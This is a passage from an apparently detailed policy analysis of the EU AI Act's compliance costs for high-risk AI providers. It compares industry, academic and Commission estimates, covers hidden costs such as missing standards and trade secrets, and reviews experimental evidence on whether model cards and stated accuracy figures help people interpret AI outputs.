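| The same 10%, after business as usual | €2.4 billion |

If paperwork makes up 27% of the lowest total, it would cost about €660 million over five years. None of this was due in those years because the duties had not yet begun.

CEPS replied in September 2021 that the €31 billion figure was a gross exaggeration because Mueller had ignored both reductions. It added that he had treated entire sectors as high-risk when the proposal listed only particular uses within them. In education, for instance, the rules covered only AI that assesses students or decides who is admitted.

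Mueller defended his figure to Tech Monitor. He called the 10% arbitrary and pointed out that the sectors named in the proposal produce up to 35% of Europe's economic value. He argued that vague definitions and the power to extend the list would raise the share. He also asked why Europe needed the law if companies already did what it required. The Commission's spokesperson answered that companies' goodwill was not enough to protect people's safety and rights.

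Mueller was right that the 10% figure has little support. Renda and colleagues wrote that the proportion was unknown, and the Commission assumed a range of 5% to 15%. But a sector's share of the economy is a poor estimate of the share of AI that is high-risk. A bank uses AI to sort its post as well as to score borrowers, and only the scoring is high-risk. Even with his 35%, the same calculation gives €11 billion before deducting what companies would spend anyway, about a third of the total he announced. His question about existing practice is a fair challenge to the law's benefits, but it does not justify counting work companies would do anyway as a cost of the law.

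Mueller and Commission staff also disagreed about whether to include the quality management system. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’*, Mueller says his figure includes it, while Commission staff say they left it out because most companies making AI already have one, so including it would be "misleading". The €400,000 figure does include the system, but the €31 billion figure matches a series that leaves it out.

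This omission affects CEPS's lower totals just as much. The 2025 forecast implies about 39,000 high-risk units. If each belonged to a different company that did not already have a quality management system, upkeep at €71,400 per company would total €2.8 billion a year, nearly four times the study's €726 million for that year. If every company had ten units, the total would be €280 million. These illustrations are rough, since a unit is €170,000 of AI and need not be a separate product, but they show that the economy-wide cost depends on how many companies share the market, which the study did not estimate.

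Another weakness makes the totals too high: the method divides market size by a development cost, but a company can sell the same software many times. With sales of €2 million, the CV company would count as nearly 12 units spending €344,000 a year on compliance, although it has only one tool. Intellera avoided this problem in one scenario by using research and development spending instead of market value.

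On its page for the full report, *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), ITIF expects the Act to deter investment in start-ups, slow the adoption of digital technology and drive entrepreneurs abroad. None of these totals include those costs, which ITIF treats as unquantifiable. Mueller, however, put the reduction in investment at almost 20%.

### The Commission's own total

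The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) gives a much lower compliance cost of €100 million to €500 million by 2025, equal to at most 4% to 5% of investment in high-risk AI. Verification would add 2% to 5%, or around €100 million. Assuming that 15% of the €66.3 billion market forecast for 2025 is high-risk and that compliance costs 5% of that share gives €497 million, close to the upper end of the Commission's range. The Commission's total therefore appears to cover a single year and should be compared with the study's €726 million for 2025.

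The Commission worked from the same study but counted fewer costs. It assigned the cost of human oversight to the organisations that use the systems and, as its staff explained, left out the cost of the quality management system. Haataja and Bryson stress that the impact assessment and the supporting study are therefore separate sources, and that the Center for Data Innovation apparently missed the distinction. Readers who see "the Commission's estimate" in a newspaper need to check which document it comes from.

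*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a study of how EU rules influence other countries, adds the Commission's two percentages to get a cost of 6% to 10% of investment in high-risk AI. It suggests that prices for EU products may rise by the same amount, and that the true cost could be higher.

The UK government's own modelling, commissioned in 2023 and titled *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance*, criticises the EU study for covering only compliance costs. Those costs alone cannot show whether small firms suffer disproportionately, how much of the cost consumers pay, or how the rules affect trust and uncertainty in the market. The effects on trust and uncertainty could favour the law, so a fuller model would not necessarily make it look worse.

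### Newer figures from industry

DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology and other digital companies, has put another total into circulation. DIGITALEUROPE's *The Executive Brief* (2025) gives €3.3 billion as the annual cost of complying with the AI Act if 10% of AI products fall under it, and credits the 2021 study. The study does contain this number, but as the cost to the whole world in 2025. The corresponding cost for the EU is €726 million. The main economy-wide figures compare as follows:

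| Figure | Produced by | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| €31 billion, 2021 to 2025 | Mueller | All AI systems, no existing practice, no quality management system |
| €2.4 billion, 2021 to 2025 | Renda and colleagues | 10% of systems, five requirements, after business as usual |
| €1.45 billion in 2025 | Renda and colleagues | The same, plus an outside examination of every high-risk system |
| €100 million to €500 million by 2025 | European Commission | 5% to 15% of systems, without human oversight or quality management |
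| €3.3 billion a year | DIGITALEUROPE | The study's worldwide cost for 2025, presented as the cost of the Act |

The €1.45 billion estimate assumes that an outside body examines each high-risk system separately, at a total cost of €23,000 per system, or €16,800 if the product already needs an assessment under another law. Most systems in Annex III need no such examination. Experts told the team that notified bodies rarely, if ever, examine software in this way.

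Interviews with companies provide evidence independent of the 2021 study. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, report on 23 organisations with between 5 and about 4,000 employees. Providers expected to spend about €100,000 a year on compliance staff, plus 10% to 20% of the founders' or managers' time, which the researchers consider a significant burden for a start-up with fewer than 20 employees. A medical technology company estimated its certification costs at more than €200,000. Legal technology companies reported costs of €200,000 to €300,000 a year.

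These amounts are mostly expectations from firms that have an interest in lighter rules. Kilian sits on the board of the German AI Association and runs a company that tests AI systems, so he represents providers but also sells a service that the rules make more valuable. Even so, the €100,000 is close to the 2021 estimate of one full-time employee, if that employee earns about €51 an hour instead of €32. The interviews also support the idea that experience lowers the cost, since established healthcare providers felt better prepared than companies in education, which had no earlier rules to build on. Some legal technology firms hoped that compliance would win them customers.

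A year later, Bonefeld-Dahl (2026) used the same interviews as the source for a far larger number. In *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, she wrote that a company with 50 employees making AI for machines, medical devices or radio equipment would face initial costs of €320,000 to €600,000. Bonefeld-Dahl, the director general of DIGITALEUROPE, was campaigning to move such products out of the main part of the Act. Her article also repeats Mueller's €31 billion figure in its headline and his figure of 40% of profits in its text.

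Her lower figure is nearly identical to the 2021 study's maximum of €319,000 for a company of that size without a quality management system. Her footnote for the higher figure lists €300,000 for annual operations, €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff, all from Kilian and colleagues. These add up to €600,000, but they come from different companies in different industries. Two of them are also yearly costs that partly overlap, so adding them counts some spending twice.

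The companies she describes also tend to have a quality management system already, because they make regulated products. For a firm with 50 employees in that position, Renda and colleagues estimated first-year costs of €159,000 to €202,000. That includes €62,400 for the full-time employee, which they wrote such companies would pay anyway. Without it, the estimate is about €97,000 to €140,000, less than half of Bonefeld-Dahl's lower figure.

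Her article also describes a manufacturer whose safety barriers kept stopping production at night because animals set them off. The company had developed an AI camera to tell animals from people, but abandoned the project after looking at the Act's requirements, including the extended technical documentation, bias evidence and security tests. If the account is accurate, society lost the camera's benefits, and that loss appears in none of the averages or totals because the company never spent anything on compliance.

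DIGITALEUROPE's brief includes a similar case from recruitment. An IT consultancy gave up a tool meant to help a government agency screen applicants more fairly. It believed that testing for bias required data on ethnicity, which it could not use under the GDPR without each applicant's explicit consent. The obstacle was a conflict the firm saw between two laws, which a shorter technical file would not have removed.

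## Costs the official estimates leave out or guess at

The estimates so far assume that a provider knows what the law requires, writes each document once and loses nothing by handing it over. In practice, a provider may have to interpret vague requirements without a technical standard, supply the same facts to several authorities and rewrite the documentation whenever the system changes. Some providers also fear that disclosure will expose their trade secrets. Of these costs, the Commission has estimated an economy-wide total only for the lack of standards, and it based that total on a very small survey.

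### Missing standards

The Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate but sets no numerical threshold. The CV company therefore has to decide how accurate a ranking of applicants must be, which tests can show this and how to present the results. A harmonised standard would give it a method that authorities presume to be sufficient. Without a standard, the company may pay for an expert opinion and still learn years later that an authority disagrees.

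Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) write in *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* that such opinions are the only medium-term way to comply while standards are missing, and that they burden small firms most. In the Commission's public consultation, 62 replies from companies that develop AI named the lack of standards, guidance and other tools as the main obstacle. Uncertainty about which rules apply came second, with 52.

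The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023, and they missed the deadline of 31 August 2025. In the newsletter article *What happened*, Smith attributes the slow progress to the committee's unusual size and need for consensus, and to the Commission wanting standards for matters on which no established practice exists.

The European Parliament and Council acknowledged in the July 2026 amendment that the delay had made compliance more burdensome than expected, but did not say by how much. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the proposal for the amendment, estimates that missing standards raise compliance and verification costs by 34% on average. In September 2025, Commission officials had surveyed signatories of the AI Pact, companies that have pledged to follow parts of the Act early. They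 received 44 responses, and respondents chose which sections to answer.

The officials did not publish their intermediate steps, but the following calculation reproduces their result:

| Expected increase in cost | Share of respondents | Value used | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 80% | 20% | 80% | 16.0% |
| 50% to 80% | 13.33% | 65% | 8.7% |
| 20% to 50% | 26.67% | 35% | 9.3% |
| No figure given | 40% | 0% | 0% |
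| **Average** | | | **34%** |

They then applied the 34% to the Commission's older baseline of €100 million to €500 million a year for compliance, plus €100 million for verification:

*0.34 × (€100 m + €100 m) = €68 m*

*0.34 × (€500 m + €100 m) = €204 m*

The zero in the fourth row is hard to justify, because the Commission describes these companies as unable to disclose a figure, not as expecting no increase. Among the 60% who gave a figure, the average expected increase is 34% ÷ 0.6, or about 57%, which puts the extra cost at €113 million to €340 million a year. Even this may be too low, because 80% is the minimum for the top group. If those companies expected their costs to double, the average would be 63%.

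The sample is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. The survey received 44 responses, and the percentages only fit if 15 or 30 respondents answered this question. That means either 9 or 18 companies supplied the figures behind an estimate for the whole EU. Nearly half of all respondents had more than 750 employees. The companies were also predicting a cost, and they had some reason to predict a high one, since more than half of those who answered another question named the late standards as a problem. The Commission itself writes that no reliable calculations of compliance costs exist yet.

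If the CV company's first-year paperwork costs €20,000 with standards in place, it would cost €6,800 more without them at a 34% increase, or about €11,300 more at 57%. However, the survey asked about all compliance costs, so the increase for paperwork alone could be different.

The Commission counted the €68 million to €204 million as a saving because the amendment postpones the duties until standards should be ready. Providers save this money only if the standards are ready in time. The first standard written for the Act, EN 18286 on quality management systems, was published by the end of July 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It became applicable on 14 October 2026, after the Commission published a decision on it in the EU's Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory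 purposes*. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the procedure: the Commission first checks whether a standard reflects the law, and once the Official Journal lists the standard, providers who follow it are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The CV company therefore has a recognised method for its most expensive duty, but not yet for stating how accurate its ranking is.

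The Commission intends to issue interim guidelines if other standards are still missing in 2027, according to CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*. Companies could use the guidelines to see what the Commission expects, but guidelines don't create a presumption of conformity.

Applying the finished standards also costs money. Hacker and colleagues count about 35 standardisation projects, and companies told them that some of the standards would take at least twelve months to implement.

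### The same facts in several files

Many providers of high-risk AI already write similar documents under other laws. This reduces the cost of the AI Act if the authorities accept those documents, but if each authority wants the same facts in its own format, companies have to pay again to supply information the authorities could already get.

The most detailed evidence comes from Hacker and colleagues, who conducted 15 interviews in September and October 2025 and then held a workshop with companies and civil society organisations. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, commissioned the work and the German AI Association supported it. Interviewees described three kinds of overlap:

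- **Banking.** The online bank N26 saw "more or less 90% overlap" between the Act's conformity assessment and part of the German rules on risk management in banks.
- **Medical devices.** The head of compliance at Tiplu, a company in the health sector, said that human oversight was the only really new element in the Act.
- **Incident reports.** The software company SAP expected to report the same incident under the AI Act, the Data Act and cybersecurity law.

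These are impressions from people who deal with the rules, none of whom timed the work. A rough calculation still shows how much the cost depends on reuse. Renda and colleagues put the cost of writing a technical file at €4,800. If N26's 90% applied to the writing time, a bank that could reuse its documents would pay €480, while a bank that had to start again would pay the full €4,800 for a file that is one-tenth new.

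Some of the interviewees' complaints concern contradictions between laws, which a company cannot resolve by copying text. Medical device law requires clinical evidence before a product gets its CE mark, which shows that it meets EU rules. According to Hacker and colleagues, the AI Act suggests that the mark comes before the clinical evaluation. They also object to stating "accuracy" for medical AI, since a single rate can mislead. For example, a test that declares everyone healthy is 99% accurate for a disease that affects one person in a hundred. Device law instead requires clinical studies and a favourable balance of benefits and risks.

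No product safety law covers recruitment software, so the CV company faces the problem mainly through data protection. The German AI Association (2026), which represents AI companies, points out that one AI system can require up to four assessments of data protection and fundamental rights. The legal questions differ, but every assessment needs the same description of the system's architecture, data flows, security and context of use. Employers would carry out most of these assessments and ask the CV company for the facts. If 100 employers each sent a questionnaire that took two hours to answer, the company would spend 200 hours a year, or €6,400 at the wage in the 2021 study. That is 80% of the €8,000 for its own paperwork.

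Much of this work would exist without the AI Act. Good instructions for use could reduce it, because the company could send every employer the same document. The association also warns that large customers use contracts to shift their own duties onto small providers. The CV company would then have to answer for how recruiters use the tool, which it can't control.

From 2 December 2027, certain deployers, including public employers, must assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before using it and send the results to the market surveillance authority. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission published a draft template for this assessment in November 2026. A ministry that has already done a data protection assessment only has to complement it. The German AI Association objects that the Act does not define "complement", so cautious organisations will do both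 assessments in full.

Duplication seems to trouble a minority of firms. In a Commission panel of small and medium-sized enterprises, 8% named bureaucratic hurdles or duplication as a difficulty with the AI Act, while 30% were unsure about its scope. That fits the interviews, where banks and medical device makers complained most strongly.

Some civil society organisations accept that the laws need better coordination but distrust efforts to simplify them. Jürgen Bering of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil rights organisation, told Hacker and colleagues that "simplification" is often a cover for dismantling protections. A single law that applies across sectors can also save work. The German AI Association wants AI in regulated products to stay fully under the Act, because a company that sells in several sectors can then use the same quality management system and documentation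 for all of them.

### Rewriting the file after each change

Providers must keep the technical documentation up to date. When the CV company retrains its ranking model on newer applications, it has to repeat the tests and revise the accuracy figures, including those for specific groups of people. It may also have to update the descriptions of the known limitations and the training data, as well as the instructions for use.

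An interviewee at Jungheinrich, a forklift manufacturer, approved of transparency but would rather simply register a system than produce "20 or 50 required documents" and keep them up to date. The interviewee did not yet know how the company would cope when systems changed.

In the 2021 estimate, describing the finished system and documenting its programming and training together take about 18 hours a year and cost €581. If the CV company redid this work after every update, the extra cost would be:

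| Updates per year | Total for these two items | Extra compared with the 2021 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | €581 | none |
| 4 | €2,325 | €1,744 |
| 12 | €6,976 | €6,395 |

Monthly updates would raise the yearly cost of paperwork from about €8,000 to €14,400. This figure probably overstates the cost of routine retraining, since most of the text would stay the same, but it understates the cost of a new design, which may count as a *substantial modification* and require a new conformity assessment. The Act exempts changes from this requirement if the provider planned and documented them at the first assessment. The CV company can therefore save work by describing in advance how it will retrain the model and how much the results may change.

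A company that builds on somebody else's model doesn't control when that model changes. Suppose the CV company uses an outside language model to extract work experience from CVs, and the supplier replaces it with a new version. The new version may read gaps in employment differently and alter the ranking, even though the company hasn't changed its own software. The company then has to retest the tool and find out what the supplier changed.

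Hacker and colleagues found that small firms often could not get such information. The initial provider of a system must help a firm that takes it over, but this duty does not extend to suppliers of general-purpose models. The written agreement required by Article 25 helps only if the supplier will sign one with useful terms, and a firm with 20 employees has little bargaining power with a large model developer. A firm can download an open-source model and keep a fixed version, so no supplier can change it without warning, but the firm may never learn how the developer trained it. A small legal technology company told the researchers that this made compliance in high-risk uses extremely difficult.

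Suppliers reasonably reply that they can't tell a customer everything it needs to know because they don't know what the customer will use the model for. The interviewee at Jungheinrich called this a chicken-and-egg problem. For example, only a company that uses a model to assess CVs can test how the model handles gaps in employment.

If the CV company changed its model but left last year's accuracy figures in the file, recruiters and inspectors would rely on figures for the old model. Some of the updating work is therefore needed to keep the file useful, although that argument is weaker for items that nobody consults, such as a diagram of software components.

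### Trade secrets

The technical file describes what the ranking optimises for, how much each parameter matters and where the training data came from. A competitor could use this to copy the tool, and applicants could use it to fill their CVs with whatever the model scores highly.

Neither group has a right to see the file, and Article 78 of the Act obliges authorities and notified bodies to protect trade secrets, including source code, with narrow exceptions such as revealing wrongdoing in the public interest. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need for their work, and they must protect it against cyberattacks and delete it when they no longer need it. They can demand the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and the documentation and tests have not been enough.

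These rules make disclosure to competitors unlikely if everyone follows them, but they can't rule out a leak or a break-in. In its 2025 working document, the European Commission noted that many of the countries that had already set up supervision had split it among several authorities, which increases the number of offices that might hold a copy.

The official estimate covers only the work of protecting secrets. Renda and colleagues allowed 780 minutes (13 hours) for it, or €416. A leak could cost far more, perhaps the whole value of the CV company's product. The probability of a leak is unknown because no authority has yet had reason to request a file under these duties, so there is no record of leaks to estimate it from.

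Trade secrets cause a more immediate problem between companies. Confidentiality protects the CV company, but it also gives the company's model supplier a reason to withhold information, such as details about training data. The CV company must then document a component it can examine only from the outside.

Civil society organisations complained to Hacker and colleagues that the public sees very little of what providers write, which limits outside oversight. For example, journalists and researchers can't check the CV company's claims about discrimination if only an authority may read them. Publishing more would improve outside oversight but also increase the risk to trade secrets.

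### Investment and product launches

These costs could lead a company to abandon a new product that it expects to earn less than compliance would cost, and compliance budgets leave out that loss. At about €8,000 a year, the paperwork alone would stop only products with very low expected earnings. Maintaining a quality management system, at €15,600 to €62,400 a year, would stop many more.

The best direct evidence on the AI Act again comes from the interviews by Hacker and colleagues. Some companies said they deliberately limit or avoid high-risk AI, even when they lose business as a result. Others reported longer development times, customers who had become reluctant to adopt AI, and investors who considered such ventures too risky or complicated. The researchers chose their interviewees to cover a range of views, so the interviews can't be used to estimate how common these reactions are.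 They also did not count abandoned products or measure lost investment. Mueller forecast that the Act would reduce AI investment by almost 20%, but did so before the law existed.

The interviews also suggest that some business moves to other firms instead of disappearing. Customers increasingly turn to large providers because they assume these comply. An interviewee at the German company Empion said that firms that take the Act seriously are at a disadvantage for now, since others ignore it while no authority enforces it. Both effects hurt small companies that prepare early, though enforcement should reduce the second.

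Michael Kolain of the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, a German digital rights organisation, rejected the whole argument as premature. He said that nobody knows yet how the provisions will work in practice, and that one should ask whom the lost innovation would have served. If the CV company withdraws a tool because it cannot show that the tool treats women fairly, the law has worked as intended.

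Economists have measured how the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, affected the supply of apps and investment in young technology firms. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the law caused about a third of the available apps to disappear, and that the number of new apps halved in the following quarters. Using a market model, they estimated that consumers' benefit from apps fell by about a third in the long run. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, compared young technology firms in the EU with those in the United States. After the law took effect, the EU firms closed fewer funding deals and raised less money than the American firms.

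Unlike the interviews, both studies have data from before and after the law. But they measure the effect of the GDPR as a whole, which also restricts what firms may do with personal data. An app that made money by selling users' data may have disappeared because of those restrictions rather than the paperwork. The GDPR also applies to almost every firm that handles personal data, whereas the Commission expects 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk. And many of the apps cost little to build, so even a small burden could make their developers give up. The CV company has invested €170,000 and has paying customers, so it is less likely to withdraw an existing tool. But its compliance costs per product are probably much higher than an app developer's, so it might well decide not to launch a second one.

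The EU's medical device rules resemble the AI Act more closely, because they also require technical documentation, a quality management system and a conformity assessment. They have applied since 2021 and gave makers of older devices until May 2024 to obtain new certificates. In March 2023 legislators extended the deadline to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk, because too few manufacturers had certificates and hospitals faced shortages. Much of the delay arose at the notified bodies, which lacked the capacity to examine so many products in time. Makers of medical AI could face the same delays, and companies told Hacker and colleagues that these bodies were already overstretched. The CV company can't be delayed this way because it assesses itself.

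## Whether written information helps users interpret AI outputs

Defenders of the instructions for use argue that the provider knows where its system fails and the deployer does not, so a recruiter who sees only a score cannot tell how far to trust it. This is a good reason to give recruiters the information, but even an accurate document may not change their decisions. In most experiments, short statements about a system's accuracy or weaknesses change how often people follow it, but they much less often produce large gains in correct decisions.

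### What the provider knows

The CV company can run its tool on thousands of past applications and compare the scores with how the people hired turned out. It might find that the tool underrates applicants who have changed careers. A recruiter who fills 40 vacancies a year is unlikely to notice this, because a wrong score looks like a right one and she never sees how the applicants she rejected would have performed. Intuition doesn't help much either. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) point out in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* that people often expect AI models to behave as humans do, and so overlook ways a model may fail.

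A company could correct a known weakness instead of describing it, but Cabrera and colleagues give several reasons why developers often don't. In earlier interviews, developers said that fixing one problem could make the model fail in unrelated ways, and some avoided updates for that reason. Fixing a fault may also require training data that is expensive or hard to find. Many systems therefore go on sale with known weaknesses that their users have to work around.

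Users who are told nothing about a system's quality may assume it is high. *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, a study of physicians, did not tell participants whether its AI system had passed any validation. The paper supposes that they believed that it had and that it was free of errors.

Such trust can do harm even among specialists. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a pilot study of lung cancer detection on chest X-rays, radiologists had a false-negative rate of 2.7% without AI and between 20.7% and 33.0% when the AI wrongly reported no abnormality. Researchers call following a wrong AI output overreliance. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following correct outputs and overriding wrong ones.

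### How often "likely good hire" is right

Suppose that the CV tool puts the label "likely good hire" next to some applicants, and that the instructions for use state two rates from the company's tests:

- **Sensitivity, 80%.** Of the applicants who would do the job well, 80% get the label.
- **False-positive rate, 20%.** Of the applicants who would not do it well, 20% get the label anyway.

To interpret the label, the recruiter also needs the base rate, the share of all applicants who would do the job well. If it is 10%, then 1,000 applicants divide as follows:

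| | Would do well | Would not do well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 80 | 180 | 260 |
| No label | 20 | 720 | 740 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The label is right for 80 of the 260 applicants who get it, or 31%. In general:

*share of correct labels = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))*

*(0.8 × 0.1) ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.31*

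A recruiter who reads "likely" as "more likely than not" is therefore mistaken, because only 31% of applicants with the label are suitable. The label is still useful, since 10% of all applicants are suitable and less than 3% of those without the label are. It is a good reason to interview an applicant, but not to hire them without an interview.

The same label from the same software is right 80% of the time for a vacancy where half the applicants would do well. The provider can't print one figure that suits every vacancy because it doesn't know the base rate, meaning the share of applicants who would do well. The employer can estimate the base rate from past hiring but doesn't know the tool's sensitivity, so neither can work out alone how often the label is right.

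An accuracy figure alone would not be enough to interpret the tool's labels. The tool in the table is right about 800 of 1,000 applicants, an accuracy of 80%. Another tool with a sensitivity of 20% and a false-positive rate of 13.3% would also be 80% accurate, but of the 140 applicants it labelled, only 20 (14%) would be suitable. Article 13 leaves the choice of metrics open, so a provider might state the accuracy and omit the sensitivity and false-positive rate, which a recruiter needs.

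The rates can also differ between groups. If sensitivity is only 50% for career changers, the tool misses half of the suitable ones. A recruiter who knows this can read career changers' CVs even when the label is missing.

### Five steps from the document to the decision

The instructions improve a hiring decision only if all of the following happen:

1. The information is true.
2. It reaches the recruiter at the screen.
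3. She reads it.
4. She understands it.
5. She decides differently because of it.

If each of the five steps succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five would succeed only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). The 80% figure is invented, and real steps are not independent, but the calculation shows how a duty can fail even when each step is likely to succeed.

Even the first step is hard for the CV company. It knows how well people perform on the job only if employers hired them, so it has to guess how many suitable applicants its tool would have missed among the rest. The second step can also fail, because whoever buys the software may file the instructions away before any recruiter sees them.

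Two American law professors, Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, make the best-known case against relying on disclosure in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014). They argue that mandated disclosure, for instance in consumer loans, medical consent forms and website terms, is very common and usually fails. People avoid unfamiliar and complicated decisions, so they skip the documents, and many who do read them lack the literacy or numeracy to use them. Each document tends to be too long, and people have to divide their attention among many of them. Legislators keep choosing disclosure because it looks cheap and provokes little opposition. Ben-Shahar and Schneider doubt that simpler wording would help, because shortening the description of a complicated matter does not make the matter itself simple.

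Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil are more hopeful in *Full Disclosure* (2007). They agree that many disclosure rules fail, but argue that some succeed because people come to use the information routinely when and where they make decisions. One of their examples is the letter grade for hygiene that Los Angeles restaurants display at the entrance, which diners can act on without reading the inspection report. The equivalent for the CV tool would be a line beside the label, such as "about 3 in 10 applicants with this label do well in jobs like this one".

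The objection also applies less to deployers than to the consumers and patients whom Ben-Shahar and Schneider mainly discuss. An employer with 50 recruiters can have one specialist read the instructions and turn them into rules for the rest, such as not rejecting a career changer on the score alone. But the objection applies to a shop owner who hires twice a year about as much as it does to a consumer.

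Experiments have tested parts of this chain. None of those below used instructions for use written to Article 13, and none studied recruiters.

### What developers write when nobody makes them

The largest body of evidence on the content of AI documentation concerns *model cards*, short structured documents about a model's purpose, performance and limits. Developers publish them voluntarily, mostly for other developers. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined the 74,970 models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, as of October 2022. Of these, 32,111 (43%) had a card, and these models accounted for 90.5% of all downloads.

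Most of the cards left out what a user would need in order to judge an output:

| Section of the card | All 32,111 cards | The 100 most downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |

The evaluation sections tended to report one figure for a whole test dataset, which can hide errors that affect a particular group. Many limitations sections on popular cards contained general disclaimers, such as "not intended for production", which may protect the developer but don't help a user decide which outputs to doubt. Liang and colleagues detected the sections by keyword, so they checked whether a section existed but not whether it was accurate.

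Newer studies are much smaller. *Learning From the Best* (2026) looked at 18 popular cards and found sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of them. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, 2025) compared ten cards and three earlier quantitative studies with 26 guidelines on ethics and AI, and concluded that developers stress a model's capabilities and reliability but overlook fairness, explainability and user autonomy.

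When developers can choose what to document, they describe how they trained the model, which they know best, and often leave out where it fails. This is a point in favour of prescriptive duties, because a legal list would make them write something about the model's limits, though not necessarily anything specific. On Hugging Face, for example, 542 of the 639 sections on environmental impact consisted of text that model-building tools had inserted automatically.

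Liang and colleagues also tested whether better model cards increase downloads. One of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Each card was roughly 600 words long and took about 40 minutes to write. The team tracked weekly downloads for three weeks before and after adding the cards, and compared them with downloads of 92 similar models. In one batch of 16 models, downloads rose by 29%, with no significant change in the comparison group. In the other batch of 26, they rose by 2.2%, against 2.4% in the comparison group. The team suspects that the American Thanksgiving holiday hid an effect in the larger batch.

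Even the 29% figure is little evidence about interpretation, because downloads measure whether people chose a model, not whether they understood it. A candid model card should sometimes put people off. If the CV company admitted that its tool did badly on scanned documents, an employer with a paper archive would be right not to buy it. The result suggests that good documentation can attract users, which gives providers a commercial reason to write it.

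### Reading and understanding

In *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) interviewed ten experts and then 20 analysts who used machine learning at work without having studied it. Participants thought aloud while exploring the model card for a model that classifies a text's sentiment as positive or negative. Using the standard card alone, almost half of the analysts could not correctly explain what the model did, and three of those who could were unsure of their answer. The card followed the usual format, but it relied on technical terms and spread its information over two pages.

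The researchers built a second version of the card with plainer language, warnings and a function for trying out sentences. Eighteen of the 20 analysts found it easier to read and understand. All 20 saw the standard card first and then a demonstration of the new one, so part of the improvement may come from practice. Many of the helpful changes, such as a clear summary at the top, needed no interactive software.

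The interviews also suggest that few people would read such a document at work. One expert asked how many users would read all the information in advance, since some consult documentation only after they run into a problem. An analyst expected to lose patience after 30 to 40 seconds. Another looked at the card's list of unintended uses and asked how anyone would know what was unintended. The CV company faces the same difficulty when it describes foreseeable misuse, because a recruiter may not recognise her own habit in the description.

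In a larger trial, *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared a one-page card with a full report that had the same content. In the trial, 235 people in the United States wrote emails for or against two imaginary AI systems, a supermarket checkout with face recognition and a camera that reads licence plates. Each participant used the card for one system and the report for the other. Two of the researchers then scored the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

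| Participants | Score with report | Score with card | Time with report | Time with card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 AI developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| 65 compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| 105 members of the public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

Length and layout mattered far more than the reader's expertise. With the full report, compliance experts wrote worse emails than laypeople did with the card. The scoring may have favoured the card somewhat, because emails scored higher if they covered risks and their mitigation, which the card listed side by side. Some participants found the card not detailed enough for a serious decision, and Bogucka and colleagues do not want it to replace the report where a company must prove compliance.

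The emails resemble an employer's decision to buy the CV tool more than a recruiter's reading of a score, so the trial supports Fung, Graham and Weil on the purchase decision. It also suggests that providers can better meet Article 13's demand for information that is concise and complete with two documents than with one.

Wording affects understanding too. According to research that Bogucka and colleagues review, people who are weak with numbers understand a risk better as "3 out of 10" than as "30%". *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), an experiment on detecting deception, found the same kind of effect for AI. Telling people that a machine was 50% accurate increased their trust in it, although 50% is no better than chance when there are only two possible answers. When the researchers also explained the figure as a frequency, the increase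 almost disappeared.

### Whether a stated accuracy changes decisions

The most careful experiments on accuracy figures date from 2019, before most people had used a chatbot. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) recruited laypeople online to predict whether speed daters would want to see their date again. After each prediction, the recruits saw a model's prediction and could change their answer.

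In the first experiment, 1,994 people judged 40 dates each. Some learned nothing about the model's accuracy, while others read that it was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%. All saw the same model predictions. People who had read 90% or 95% adopted the model's answer more often than the others did. A bonus of 10 cents for each correct answer made no significant difference.

Halfway through, the participants learned that the model had been right on 80% of the first 20 dates. After that, the stated accuracy explained only 1.4% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer, down from about 6%. In a second experiment with 757 people, whether the stated accuracy was 60% or 90% no longer had a significant effect once participants learned that the model had been right only 55% of the time. A third experiment, with 1,042 people, confirmed that observed accuracy influences reliance regardless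 of the stated accuracy.

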